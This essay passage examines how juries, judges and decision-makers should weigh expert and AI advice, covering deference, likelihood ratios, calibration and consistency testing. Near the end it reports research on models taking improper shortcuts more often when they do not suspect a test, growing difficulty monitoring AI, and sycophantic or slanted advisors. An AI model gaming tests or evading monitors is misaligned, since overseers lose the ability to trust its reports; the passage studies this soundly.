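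Suppose that without an opposing expert, 80% of jurors believe sound research and 60% believe flawed research. If an opposing expert lowers these figures to 60% and 40%, jurors have become more sceptical but no better at telling sound research from flawed, because the gap is still 20 points. Fewer jurors accept the flawed research, but more reject the sound research. The difference between scepticism and discernment also matters for proposals to have AI systems argue against each other in front of a person.

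Later research looks more favourable. Gregory Mitchell and Brandon Garrett (2021) found that a defence expert could neutralise the prosecution's fingerprint evidence by testifying that the print was too poor for a definite judgment, or that it ruled the defendant out. Testimony about the general error rates of fingerprint analysis was less effective. In a 2024 study by Garrett, Richard Gutierrez and Nicholas Scurich, a defence witness who described research on the limits of firearms examination did reduce the impact of the prosecution's examiner.

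The fingerprint study's findings are compatible with Levett and Kovera's, although Hans contrasts them. In all of these experiments, people believed the first expert less after hearing an opposing one. That helps if the first expert was wrong or overconfident, as forensic examiners sometimes are, but hurts if the expert was right. To find out whether an opposing expert helps people tell good evidence from bad, researchers have to vary the quality of the first expert's evidence, as Levett and Kovera did.

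Discussion among jurors may help them more than opposition between experts does. *Mock Jurors' Judgments About Opposing Scientific Experts* (2021) describes an experiment in which 55 students heard one good expert and one poor one. After the students deliberated, their ratings of the defendant's culpability moved towards the better expert's side, especially among those who didn't much enjoy hard thinking. The study was small and used only students, but its result fits an experiment on DNA evidence by Hans and her colleagues, in which the jurors with the least formal education gained most from deliberating.

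### Real juries do better than the experiments suggest

Shari Seidman Diamond and colleagues studied fifty civil trials in Arizona, where jurors may question witnesses. Jurors asked experts 257 questions, of which a third were about causation and only 5.8% were about credentials or experience. In recorded deliberations, jurors argued about the substance of the testimony, and those who understood it best helped the others and had the most influence. These jurors clearly considered more than the experts' credentials, though asking a good question doesn't prove that a juror could judge the answer.

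In a classic 1960s study of American juries, the presiding judge would have reached the same verdict as the jury in 78% of cases, both criminal and civil. If jurors couldn't follow the evidence, one would expect them to disagree with the judge more often in difficult cases, but they didn't. However, Hans cites a finding that only 7.35% of federal judges studied science or technology in college, so a judge and a jury may agree because they misunderstood the evidence in the same way.

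Lempert assessed thirteen complex trials himself. He considered eleven of the verdicts at least moderately defensible, and Hans attributes the problems in the other two partly to lawyers and judges. In an asbestos trial, the plaintiffs' expert testified that their lung disease gets worse over time. The defence called nobody to explain that it progresses differently in different people, so the jury awarded damages as though every plaintiff would become as ill as the worst affected. An opposing expert would have helped by supplying that missing fact, which jurors can absorb more easily than a criticism of someone's methods.

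Statistics cause trouble even when the testimony is accurate. Suppose an expert testifies that a random person has a 1% chance of matching DNA from a crime scene, and the defendant matches. People tend to conclude that he is 99% likely to be guilty, a mistake known as the prosecutor's fallacy. If the DNA could have come from any of 10,001 people, all equally likely at the outset, then the true source matches and so do about 100 others. With no other evidence, the chance that it is the defendant's is

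$$\frac{1}{1 + 10{,}000 \times 0.01} = \frac{1}{101} \approx 1\%$$

Defence lawyers can make the opposite mistake by arguing that a match is worthless because 100 other people share it. The match has a likelihood ratio of 100 and raises the probability from one in 10,001 to one in 101. Jurors who already have other strong evidence against the defendant should end up much more confident than that.

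### When the expert is a machine

If a human expert relies on AI to reach an opinion, Rule 702 applies to the testimony as usual. It's less clear what happens when no expert is involved. For example, a police employee might run a photograph through facial recognition software and tell the jury the result without knowing how the software works. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed Rule 707 for such cases. Under the 2025 version, machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have had to meet the same reliability standards as an expert's testimony.

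Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8–1 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department dissenting. According to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), the American Bar Association opposed it as redundant, while the American Civil Liberties Union and others told the committee that courts were already facing the problem, especially in criminal cases. Many commenters also thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

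In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but decided not to publish it again yet. The new version covers only artificial intelligence, requires advance notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

The committee's accompanying note lists good questions to ask about any AI advisor. Judges would consider whether anyone had validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, whether its training data represented the relevant population, whether anyone independent of the developer had evaluated it, and whether the other side could examine it. If nobody can explain how the system reached its answer, the judge should usually exclude the answer. As with AlphaFold2, though, good test results can make up for this, so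 an expert could still get the answer admitted by showing that the system has a low error rate.

The committee also worries that jurors can't cross-examine a machine, and suggests that judges warn them not to assume its output is reliable. Lawyers could ask a chatbot follow-up questions, but it takes no oath and has no reputation to lose, and its explanation of an answer may not describe how it actually produced that answer.

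Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to ask experts whether courts need it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* says officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

### Judges who consult chatbots themselves

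Judges have begun to use AI in their own work. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026) reports that one in three federal judges surveyed allowed AI in their chambers, one in four had no official policy, and most had not been offered training. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) describes a magistrate judge who used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that had come up. Another judge banned AI from his chambers after an intern's use of it led to a flawed opinion.

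Some judges have consulted chatbots about the law itself. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), a federal appeals court considered whether a landscaper's insurance covered his installation of a ground-level trampoline. The case turned on another point, but Judge Kevin Newsom wrote in a separate opinion that he had asked ChatGPT whether the job counted as "landscaping", and that the answer was yes. He suggested that language models could help judges find the ordinary meaning of words because they are trained on an enormous amount of ordinary writing. Later that year, in *United States v. Deleon*, he asked three models what "physically restrained" means, ten times each. The answers varied in wording but largely agreed.

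James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein object to this practice in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026). They argue that models' answers to interpretive questions are brittle and often arbitrary, and that nobody has shown that the answers measure what judges want to know, which the models' fluent prose hides. The second objection is more serious, because better models might give perfectly stable answers that still measure the wrong thing. A model learns from an uneven collection of texts, and then its developer trains it further to give answers that people like. Its answer about what "landscaping" means could reflect either process as much as ordinary usage.

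Newsom could reply that judges already rely on dictionaries and their own intuition, which have faults too. That is a fair defence of using a chatbot as one more source of ideas, but working out how much weight its answer deserves would require comparing models' answers with those of ordinary people across many disputed words.

In *Ross v. United States* (2025), the highest local court in Washington, D.C., considered whether prosecutors had proved cruelty by someone who left a dog in a parked car on a hot day. The majority found the evidence insufficient. The dissenting judge thought the danger was common knowledge, and noted that ChatGPT had said such conditions would harm a dog. The majority declined to treat a chatbot's answer as a substitute for common knowledge. They had a point, because a model trained on veterinary advice could be right about dogs and still be a poor guide to what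 their owners know.

None of the safeguards for expert testimony apply when a judge consults a chatbot in private. The parties get no notice and can't challenge the wording of the question or offer a different model's answer. Newsom published his questions and the replies, but only after the court had decided the case. A judge who wants this kind of help could send the exchange to both sides before ruling and let them respond.

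## Should a decision-maker's own view count when the advisor is better?

Some philosophers argue that if an advisor is right more often than you are, you should adopt its answer and give your own opinion no weight. Jurors and the utility's board are free to reject a better-informed advisor, but on this view, people who do so usually become less accurate.

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defended this view in a 2012 book, extending Joseph Raz's idea of preemption from political authority to belief. In her account, someone who recognises an authority on a subject keeps her own reasons but no longer uses them. She compares this to stopping at a red light because the law requires it. The driver may be in a hurry or worried about a fine, but neither affects the decision.

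### The track-record argument

Raz imagines a person who makes up her own mind and then, when an authority disagrees, gives its answer extra weight because it is more reliable. Sometimes the extra weight changes her mind, and in those cases she makes mistakes only as often as the authority does. In the other cases she keeps her own answer and is wrong as often as before. She would therefore do better to adopt the authority's answer every time. Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, quotes this passage as the most powerful support for preemption, but argues against it.

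Suppose the advisor is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions and the board about 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 34 of every hundred questions, and the advisor will be right on 27 of those. If the board overrules the advisor in half of their disagreements, and is no better than chance at picking which ones, it will be right 80% of the time, compared with 90% if it always followed the advice.

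Zagzebski also describes experiments in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one the rest, and the task is to predict the next flash. Rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People choose green only about 75% of the time, as though they could guess when red was coming. If their guesses are no better than chance, they are right about 62% of the time. Zagzebski thinks we should be more like the rats and follow an expert's advice "all of the time".

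A different argument for deferring to the advisor seems stronger. The philosopher Paulina Sliwa points out that someone who worries that her judgment is biased can't fix the problem by deliberating further, because the bias will affect her deliberation too. For example, a board that doesn't want to pay for a repair will easily think of reasons to doubt a report of a fault. So even if weighing all the evidence is better in principle, a board that weighs it badly might do better to simply follow the advice.

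The case for deference looks strongest when the advisor is far more capable than the decision-maker. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* considers AI systems that would have this advantage over people. EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* attributes to him the rule of thumb that humanity should defer to a superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true than ours.

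### What a weaker judge can still add

Raz's argument applies only when the person has no other relevant information, and in real decisions she often has some. Lackey points out that someone who follows an authority except when she knows it is wrong will do better than someone who always follows it.

Suppose the board's 70% is an average. On a fifth of the questions, its members have seen the relevant equipment themselves and are right 98% of the time. On the rest, they are right 63% of the time. If they trust themselves on that fifth and follow the advisor on everything else, they will be right nearly 92% of the time, which beats the advisor's 90%. But they have to know which questions belong to that fifth. If they instead choose a fifth on which they are right only 70% of the time, their overall accuracy drops to 86%. In this example, misplaced confidence lowers accuracy more than well-placed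 confidence raises it. So Lackey's objection succeeds against the claim that one should always follow the authority, but it gives people who are bad at recognising what they know little reason to rely on their own views.

She also denies that following an authority every time requires preemption. One could find that the authority's word always outweighs everything else. In the simpler version of the example, where the board has no special fifth, a board that weighs the evidence correctly will never overrule the advisor, but its confidence will vary. The advisor is right about 95% of the time when the board independently reached the same answer, and only about 79% of the time when the board reached the opposite answer. A board that ignores its own opinion can't tell these cases apart and will be 90% confident in both. That could matter a good deal if the board would order a repair at 95% but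 ask for an inspection first at 79%.

In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), the philosopher Christoph Jäger raises a related objection. He argues that preemption gives especially bad results when a layperson and an authority already agree. A student who has worked through a proof and then hears that her professor accepts the theorem would have to set the proof aside and believe the theorem only because the professor does. Katherine Dormandy argues that a person who has good reasons for a belief but doesn't use them isn't justified in holding it. She thinks people should base a belief on both the authority's word and any other reasons they have, and that this leads them to the truth at least as well as preemption does.

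Critics also ask what a layperson should do when an authority says something absurd. Zagzebski's example is a physician who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of her life. Zagzebski replies that the patient may conclude that the physician is no longer an authority. Lackey answers that the advice seems absurd only in light of everything else the patient knows about pills, and that this "just sounds like weighing". Lackey also worries that someone who has relied entirely on an authority, and then finds out that it was unreliable, will have ignored most of the evidence she now needs.

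Lackey instead always treats an expert as an advisor, whose testimony is weighed with other evidence, as at a trial. If experts had preemptive authority, she says, jurors would be largely superfluous. She expects a good advisor to explain the matter clearly, answer challenges, listen, and be open-minded, and she thinks laypeople can recognise these qualities even when they can't tell which of two experts is right. These criteria may work for a hospital's ethics consultant, but they are poor guidance for choosing an AI advisor, because developers can train a chatbot to be patient, clear and attentive whether or not its answers are true.

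### Has the advisor already used your evidence?

Preemptionists have a better reply to these objections than Zagzebski's. Constantin and Grundmann argue in *Epistemic Authority* that when a layperson learns what an authority believes, she gets good reason to think the authority has evaluated her evidence better than she did. She should then stop relying on that evidence directly, because adding it to the authority's judgment would in effect count it twice.

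Their argument relies on what philosophers call an undercutting defeater, a reason to think that evidence doesn't support what it seemed to. Someone who sees widgets that look red has reason to believe they are red. If a trustworthy colleague tells him that a red lamp is shining on them, they still look red to him, but he can no longer use that to tell what colour they are.

In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann limits the view further by holding that an expert's judgment displaces only the layperson's reasons that belong to the expert's domain. According to Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, Grundmann still lets the layperson reject a claim if other authorities disagree, if the expert has made a logical mistake, or if the claim has false implications for some other subject. She may not reject it merely because it strikes her as obviously false, since true claims sometimes do. For example,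 if a rope tied tightly round the equator were lengthened by 12 metres, it would hang about 1.9 metres above the ground all the way round, though most people expect the slack to be barely noticeable. Anyone advised by a system that knows much more than they do should likewise expect some of its best advice to sound wrong.

Augusto Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, also defends a narrowed version, on which laypeople may rationally disagree with authorities only in a limited range of cases. The two camps now disagree less about logic than about whether the advisor has in fact used the layperson's evidence. Grundmann thinks experts typically have. But if a board member heard the spillway gate grinding last week and told no one, the advisor hasn't used that evidence.

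### The best weight for two estimates

When the question is about a quantity, one can calculate how much the weaker opinion should count. Suppose the board and the advisor each estimate how high the reservoir will rise in the next storm. Neither is biased, meaning that over many storms their errors average out to zero. The board's standard error, which measures the typical size of its errors, is *h*, and the advisor's is *a*. Write *r* for the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. If the board gives weight *w* to the advisor's estimate and 1 − *w* to its own, the average squared error of the result is

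$$w^2a^2 + (1-w)^2h^2 + 2w(1-w)\,rha$$

Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives the weight that makes this error smallest:

$$w = \frac{h^2 - rha}{h^2 + a^2 - 2rha}$$

Suppose the board's estimate has a standard error of 10 centimetres and the advisor's has one of 4. If their errors are unrelated, the best weight for the advisor's estimate is 100/116, or 0.86, and the combined estimate has a standard error of 3.71 centimetres. Combining the advisor's estimate with a much less accurate one can therefore be better than using the advisor's alone.

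The improvement is only 7%, though, and the board can easily lose it. A plain average of the two estimates has a standard error of 5.39, which is much worse than accepting the advisor's figure. The board does better than the advisor alone only if it gives its own estimate less than 28% of the weight. If the advisor's standard error falls to 1 centimetre, the possible improvement almost disappears. The board's estimate should then get about 1% of the weight, and anything over 2% makes the result less accurate than the advisor's figure alone. Preemptionists are therefore right that when the advisor is much more accurate, decision-makers have little to gain and a lot to lose by counting their own opinion, particularly as people often misjudge how much weight to give advice.

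The best weight for the board's own estimate also depends on *r*, the correlation between its errors and the advisor's. If *r* is 0.4, which is the ratio of the two standard errors, *a/h*, that weight is exactly zero. The reason is in Constantin and Grundmann's argument. Suppose the advisor has already used everything the board knows, so that the board's estimate is the advisor's plus some unrelated mistakes. The correlation is then exactly *a/h*, so their conclusion follows if their premise is true.

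If *r* is below 0.4, the board knows something that the advisor has missed or underused. If *r* is above 0.4, the best weight for the board's own estimate is negative. At 0.6 it is −12%, so the board should move past the advisor's figure, away from its own. This makes sense if both rely on the same faulty rain forecast and the board overreacts to it more than the advisor does. The gap between their estimates then suggests the direction in which the advisor is wrong. The board's estimate is therefore still informative, although the board shouldn't move towards it. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz go further in *Yet Another Argument Against Preemption*. They take the formal set-up used by Grundmann and his co-authors, add assumptions about reliability that they consider reasonable, and argue that preemption is then false.

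In practice the board won't know *r*. If it assumes that the errors are unrelated when *r* is really 0.4, its weighted estimate will have a standard error of 4.2, slightly larger than the advisor's. That is a fair reason to stay close to the advisor's figure on questions where the board has no particular knowledge of its own, but not to ignore something the board knows that the advisor couldn't have known.

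Part of the dispute may come from the ambiguity of "defer". *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) examines Total Trust, a principle that Kevin Dorst and colleagues proposed in 2021. If you totally trust an expert about some quantity, then on learning that her estimate is above a certain number, you will expect the quantity to be above that number too. You needn't adopt her exact figure. If you trust her in this way, you also expect her to be at least as accurate as you are, and you would rather act on her estimate than on yours if you could have only one. The board should prefer the advisor's estimate if it could have only one, but it has both, and it can defer in this sense without discarding its own.

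### Lange's rule for deferring to AI

It isn't obvious that any of this applies to AI. Philosophers usually think of authorities as people who testify, and most accounts of testimony require an intention to communicate, which current AI systems probably lack. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, suggests treating AI systems as if they were human testifiers when answering such questions, without supposing that they have minds. Lange thinks some AI systems could count as authorities anyway, because authority depends on being reliable and better placed to know, not on having beliefs.

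He argues that the usual objections to preemption are worse for AI. A system with an excellent record can lead its users to assume that it has already taken their reasons into account, even when it has not. And a doctor who adopts an unexplained diagnosis from an AI system gives up her own reasons without getting any in return. So Lange proposes a total evidence view, on which the system's output is one reason that the user integrates with her others. He then turns this into a rule. The user should withhold or revisit her deference if any of four conditions holds:

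- The claim lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- Evidence suggests that the system has a systematic bias or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable authority, human or AI, disagrees with it.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

"Otherwise", the rule ends, the user defers.

It is doubtful whether this still counts as weighing. When none of the conditions holds, the user's own reasons have no effect on what she believes, as a preemptionist would recommend. The first three conditions concern the system rather than the claim, and Grundmann could accept all of them. Only the fourth lets in the user's own knowledge of the subject. Lange's rule therefore looks like a softened form of preemption with one important exception. *The Weaknesses of Weak Preemptionism* criticises some other softened versions because they cannot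 explain how a layperson could rationally keep disagreeing with an authority. Lange's fourth condition at least allows for such disagreement.

Lange could reply that "otherwise defer" is the correct weighing once the user has looked for reasons the system missed and found none. The formula supports him if the system has used all her evidence. But under his rule the user either defers or doesn't, while evidence varies in strength. A vague memory of a grinding noise should shift the board's judgment, but much less than a recording of it would. Lange mentions partial aggregation in explaining the rule, but he doesn't say how much weight the user's reasons should get once a condition is met.

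The default is also hard to reconcile with one of the benefits Lange expects, that users will stay engaged and keep their skills. A user who may defer unless she can think of an objection will practise thinking of objections less each year. Lange accepts that few current systems qualify as authorities. He thinks specialised medical imaging systems can come close if they have been through rigorous clinical validation and doctors have a way to second-guess odd results. His rule therefore doesn't cover most AI advice, and people still have to decide how far to believe it.

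One of his suggestions should be useful to both camps, whatever they think of the rest. A user who knows something the system may have missed can tell it and ask for a new assessment. The board, for example, could describe the grinding noise to the advisor and see whether its answer changes. The advisor, as the better judge, could then evaluate evidence that only the board had. The weakness of this approach is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Bell mentions it as one factor in whether people can justifiably rely on these models. If the advisor revises its answer only because the board sounded worried, the new answer just repeats the board's own opinion. The board can reduce this risk by describing the noise without saying what it thinks the noise means.

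### What a report of a fault is worth

The weighting formula covers quantities, but the board's question about the gate has a yes-or-no answer, and here the useful number is the likelihood ratio. Before the report, the board put the chance of a fault at 5%. Suppose the advisor reports a fault in 90% of faulty gates and in 10% of sound ones. The likelihood ratio is 90/10, or 9. Out of a thousand such gates, 50 would be faulty and the advisor would flag 45 of them. It would also flag 95 of the 950 sound gates. The chance that a flagged gate is faulty is therefore

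$$\frac{45}{45 + 95} \approx 32\%$$

These figures are a problem for the track-record argument. If the board assumed that every gate was sound, it would be right 95% of the time, while the advisor is right only 90% of the time. The advisor therefore fails Raz's test for being an authority for the board, yet its report of a fault makes a fault more than six times as likely as before. A preemptionist can reply that her view applies only to recognised authorities, but then she needs another account of what the board should do with the report, and the obvious one is that the board should weigh it.

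So far the calculation covers only honest errors by the advisor. Advice can also be slanted, meaning the advisor would have given it whether or not the claim was true. Lopsided training penalties could cause this, as could a maintenance contractor's interest in selling repairs. Lange's second condition is meant to catch bias, but it applies only when there is evidence of bias. Often the board will suspect bias but have no evidence either way.

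Let *m* be the chance that this report is slanted towards "faulty". If it is, the advisor reports a fault for certain. If it isn't, the advisor reports a fault in a share *s* of faulty gates and a share *f* of sound ones. The likelihood ratio becomes

$$\frac{m + (1-m)s}{m + (1-m)f}$$

With a 10% chance of slant and the same accuracy as before, the ratio is 0.91/0.19, or about 4.8, and the chance of a fault is only 20%. This modest suspicion cuts the ratio almost in half. It hardly changes how often the advisor is expected to flag a faulty gate, since the advisor was already flagging most of them. But it nearly doubles the expected rate of false alarms, which makes a report of a fault less informative.

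### Why a more capable advisor doesn't solve this

If an advisor is perfectly accurate whenever it isn't slanted, *s* is 1 and *f* is 0. The top of the fraction is then 1 and the bottom is *m*, so the likelihood ratio is 1/*m*. No advisor can do better, because the top can never be more than 1 and the bottom can never be less than *m*. If the chance of slant is 10%, a report of a fault can't have a ratio above 10.

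The table shows what this does to the board's belief, starting from 5%.

| How often an unslanted advisor is right | Chance of a fault if slant is impossible | Chance of a fault if slant has a 10% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 32% | 20% |
| 99% | 84% | 32% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 34% |
| 100% | 100% | 34% |

A perfect advisor with a 10% chance of being slanted is barely more useful to the board than an ordinary one that is certainly not slanted. To reach 95% confidence from the report alone, the board would need a likelihood ratio of 361, so the chance of slant would have to be below about 0.3%.

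Greater capability can't raise the ceiling by itself because it changes only *s* and *f*, making the advisor better at telling whether the gate is faulty. Whether the advisor reports what it finds depends on how its developer trained it and what the developer wanted. Bostrom's principle has the same gap. A superintelligence's beliefs may be more likely to be correct than ours, but people would receive its reports, and they could defer to its beliefs only if they knew that the reports matched them. Greater capability might even make matters worse if it helped a slanted advisor avoid detection.

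Asking again doesn't help much either. A slanted advisor will give the same answer each time, so even a hundred repetitions can't push the combined ratio above 1/*m*. But this limit applies only to the advisor's word. If the report leads the board to a crack that anyone can see, the crack is separate evidence, and the board can be as confident as that evidence justifies.

The ceiling also applies only to reports of a fault. An advisor slanted towards "faulty" would never report that the gate was sound, so a report of "sound" must be unslanted. It keeps its full likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of a sound gate and lowers the chance of a fault from 5% to about 0.6%. People reason the same way when a car salesman advises them not to buy a car.

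The board needs grounds for lowering *m* before it can believe a report of a fault more strongly. A single earlier report of a sound gate would rule out an advisor that calls every gate faulty, but not one that is slanted only in certain cases, such as when a missed fault would especially embarrass its developer. A spillway gate before a flood could well be such a case.

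## What do an AI advisor's track record and consistency show?

An advisor's past answers are an obvious place to look for reasons to trust it. Without knowing any engineering, the water utility's board can compare the AI's earlier reports with what engineers found when they opened the gates. It can also ask the AI about the current gate again in different words.

### Calibration and the Brier score

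A count of right and wrong answers doesn't show how confident the advisor was. Calibration is how closely an advisor's stated confidence matches the share of its claims that prove correct. If an advisor is well calibrated, about 80% of the gates it calls 80% likely to be faulty will be faulty.

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way of scoring such forecasts in 1950. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions, so lower is better. An advisor that puts the chance of a fault at 80% scores 0.04 if the gate is faulty and 0.64 if it is sound. An advisor gets its best expected score by stating its actual estimate of the probability rather than exaggerating it.

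In the earlier example, 50 of the thousand gates are faulty. The advisor flags 45 of the faulty gates and 95 of the sound ones. The table shows how it would score if it reported in different ways.

| Stated chance of a fault | Well calibrated? | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% for every gate | Yes | 0.0475 |
| 32% for flagged gates, 0.6% for the rest | Yes | 0.0355 |
| 90% for flagged gates, 10% for the rest | No | 0.0900 |

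The advisor that gives 5% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives the board no new information. The one that gives 90% flags the same gates as the one that gives 32%, but it scores worse than an advisor that never examines a gate, because it treats its hit rate as the chance that a flagged gate is faulty. A board with a long enough record could correct for this by reading "90%" as 32%.

A Brier score also means little by itself. Anyone who knows how often faults occur could score 0.0475 by forecasting that rate every time, though the score looks excellent next to the 0.25 earned by answering 50% to every question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* makes the same point about hit rates, since a forecaster who is always right about whether the sun will rise has shown no skill. Its solution is to compare forecasters with each other, including some whose ability people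 already understand.

### Records that a decision-maker can look up

According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, the forecasting website gives the major AI models the same prompt on most of its open questions, about subjects from health to geopolitics, and ranks the models as the answers become known. Developers also enter their own forecasting bots in tournaments, where professional forecasters answer some of the same questions.

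*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by 1.25 points in the spring and by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The bots have improved very fast, but a decision-maker usually consults one system rather than a team of the ten best, and four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot.

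A second record is at least as favourable to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares models with superforecasters, people who have exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the answer, disputes the claim of parity in *Not So Fast*. It reports that models have not equalled superforecasters in its work for clients, though it admits that the sample is small. It also says that Metaculus's professionals have led "by a large margin" in every competition, which was a fair description in 2025 but no longer is.

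Its better argument is that a model that follows market prices will move with the market even when the market overreacts. A record earned partly by following prices would not carry over to judging whether a spillway gate is faulty, because no market sets a price on that.

An advisor with a good average record can also be unreliable in particular areas. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. They came from crowds, not single AI systems, but either can have a good average and still be biased in some areas. The board should look for the AI's record on spillway gates and give less weight to its record on engineering questions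 in general.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis reports a "hallucination rate" for models' answers to factual questions. This is the percentage of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right, including those it declined to answer. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting, although only one model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, answered more questions correctly.

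This rate matters a good deal to someone who has just received an answer. Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly, so a ranking by accuracy alone would place them level. The first answers 59% of the other 40 wrongly (about 24) and leaves the rest unanswered, so an answer from it is right 72% of the time. The second answers only 10% of them wrongly (four), so an answer from it is right 94% of the time.

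### What a clean record leaves open

Suppose that the advisor has made *n* reports and every one was right. If its true error rate is *e*, the chance of such a run is (1 − *e*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a run that clean would have only a 5% chance of happening:

$$(1-e)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 cases without an error, the true error rate could still plausibly be 1%. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the board would need about 30,000 cases without an error, and few utilities own that many gates.

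Even a record of 300 gates gives limited evidence when faults are rare, because only about 15 of those gates would have been faulty. An advisor that caught all 15 and raised no false alarms on the other 285 could still be missing as many as 18% of faults and wrongly flagging 1% of sound gates. If both rates were that bad, a report of a fault would have a likelihood ratio of about 78 and would raise the chance of a fault from 5% to about 80%. That is far higher than the 32% the board could justify before, but it is still short of certainty, even though the advisor's record is perfect.

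The calculation depends on the old cases being a fair sample of those the board faces now. Three hundred small gates inspected in dry summers may not resemble one large gate before a flood. The calculation also can't rule out an advisor that is slanted only when the stakes are high, so the ceiling set by the chance of slant still applies.

The record also leaves out questions whose answers nobody found out. If the board opens every gate that the advisor flags and leaves the others alone, it will discover all 95 false alarms in the thousand-gate example and none of the 5 missed faults. The advisor will seem to raise many false alarms but miss no faults, when in fact it misses one fault in ten. The board could correct this by opening a random selection of the 860 unflagged gates, but it would have to open nearly 390 of them to have a 95% chance of finding even one missed fault.

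For some questions, the outcome comes too late to help judge the advisor. Good Judgment notes that Metaculus's tournament questions are short-term, which limits what anyone can conclude from them. A model that forecasts well three months ahead may or may not be good at predicting how concrete will age over thirty years.

### New versions and suspected tests

A new version of a model can be worse at the board's particular task even if it is better overall. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, scored two points higher than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's general index but three points lower on its coding index. Most of that drop came from one question-answering test, in which the new version omitted key facts more often.

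The tests change as well. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the questions behind its hallucination rate, removing those that were public or had become too easy and correcting some that were ambiguous or wrong. The changes were sensible because a model may have learned the answers to public questions in training, but scores from before and after them are not strictly comparable. The board could keep its own unpublished set of old gates with known answers and test each new version of the AI on it before relying on that version.

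Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, and monitoring them in ordinary use is getting harder. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening.

Suspecting a test can change a model's behaviour, but doesn't always. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but improper shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when told at the start of the prompt that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to the previous version, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

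Test records can understate how well a model behaves in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one. A false account of the purpose pushed its results in the opposite direction from a true one. Hsu and Arnesen suggest that models often guess the purpose wrongly and act on the guess.

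A test record can therefore mislead in either direction, and the board can't easily correct for this. The board can avoid the problem by collecting a record from ordinary use. When engineers open a gate for scheduled maintenance, they can compare what they find with what the advisor reported months earlier, when nobody was testing it.

### Asking the same question in other words

Consistency is easier to measure than accuracy because you can measure it without knowing the right answer. An advisor can be consistent by giving the same answer when a question is reworded, by giving compatible answers to different questions, or by agreeing with other advisors.

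Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Not ready for the bench*, tested how rewording affects AI models' answers to the sort of question that Judge Newsom put to ChatGPT. They asked 15 models whether the policy covered the loss in each of 138 invented insurance disputes. They put each question in nine wordings, which reversed the order of "yes" and "no", asked whether the customer was *not* covered, or asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement. The model gave the same verdict in all nine wordings in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

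That figure makes the models look worse than they were. One wording asked whether the model disagreed with the statement that the customer was not covered, which would confuse many people. GPT-4, the most consistent model, gave the same verdict in at least seven of the nine wordings for 125 of the 138 disputes. None of the models tested was a reasoning model, the kind that works through a problem before answering, and several were tiny by current standards. The study is therefore a poor guide to how often today's systems contradict themselves, but anyone can use its method of rewording a question to look for contradictions.

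Some models in the study also show why repeating a question isn't enough. When Purushothama and colleagues used the plain yes-or-no wording, both versions of the smallest Llama model answered that all 138 losses were covered. A model that says yes to everything will answer consistently when asked the same question ten times, but it will contradict itself when asked the opposite. The board can ask in one conversation whether the gate is faulty and in another whether it is sound. If the advisor says yes both times, neither answer is useful evidence of the gate's condition.

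### Answers that have to fit together

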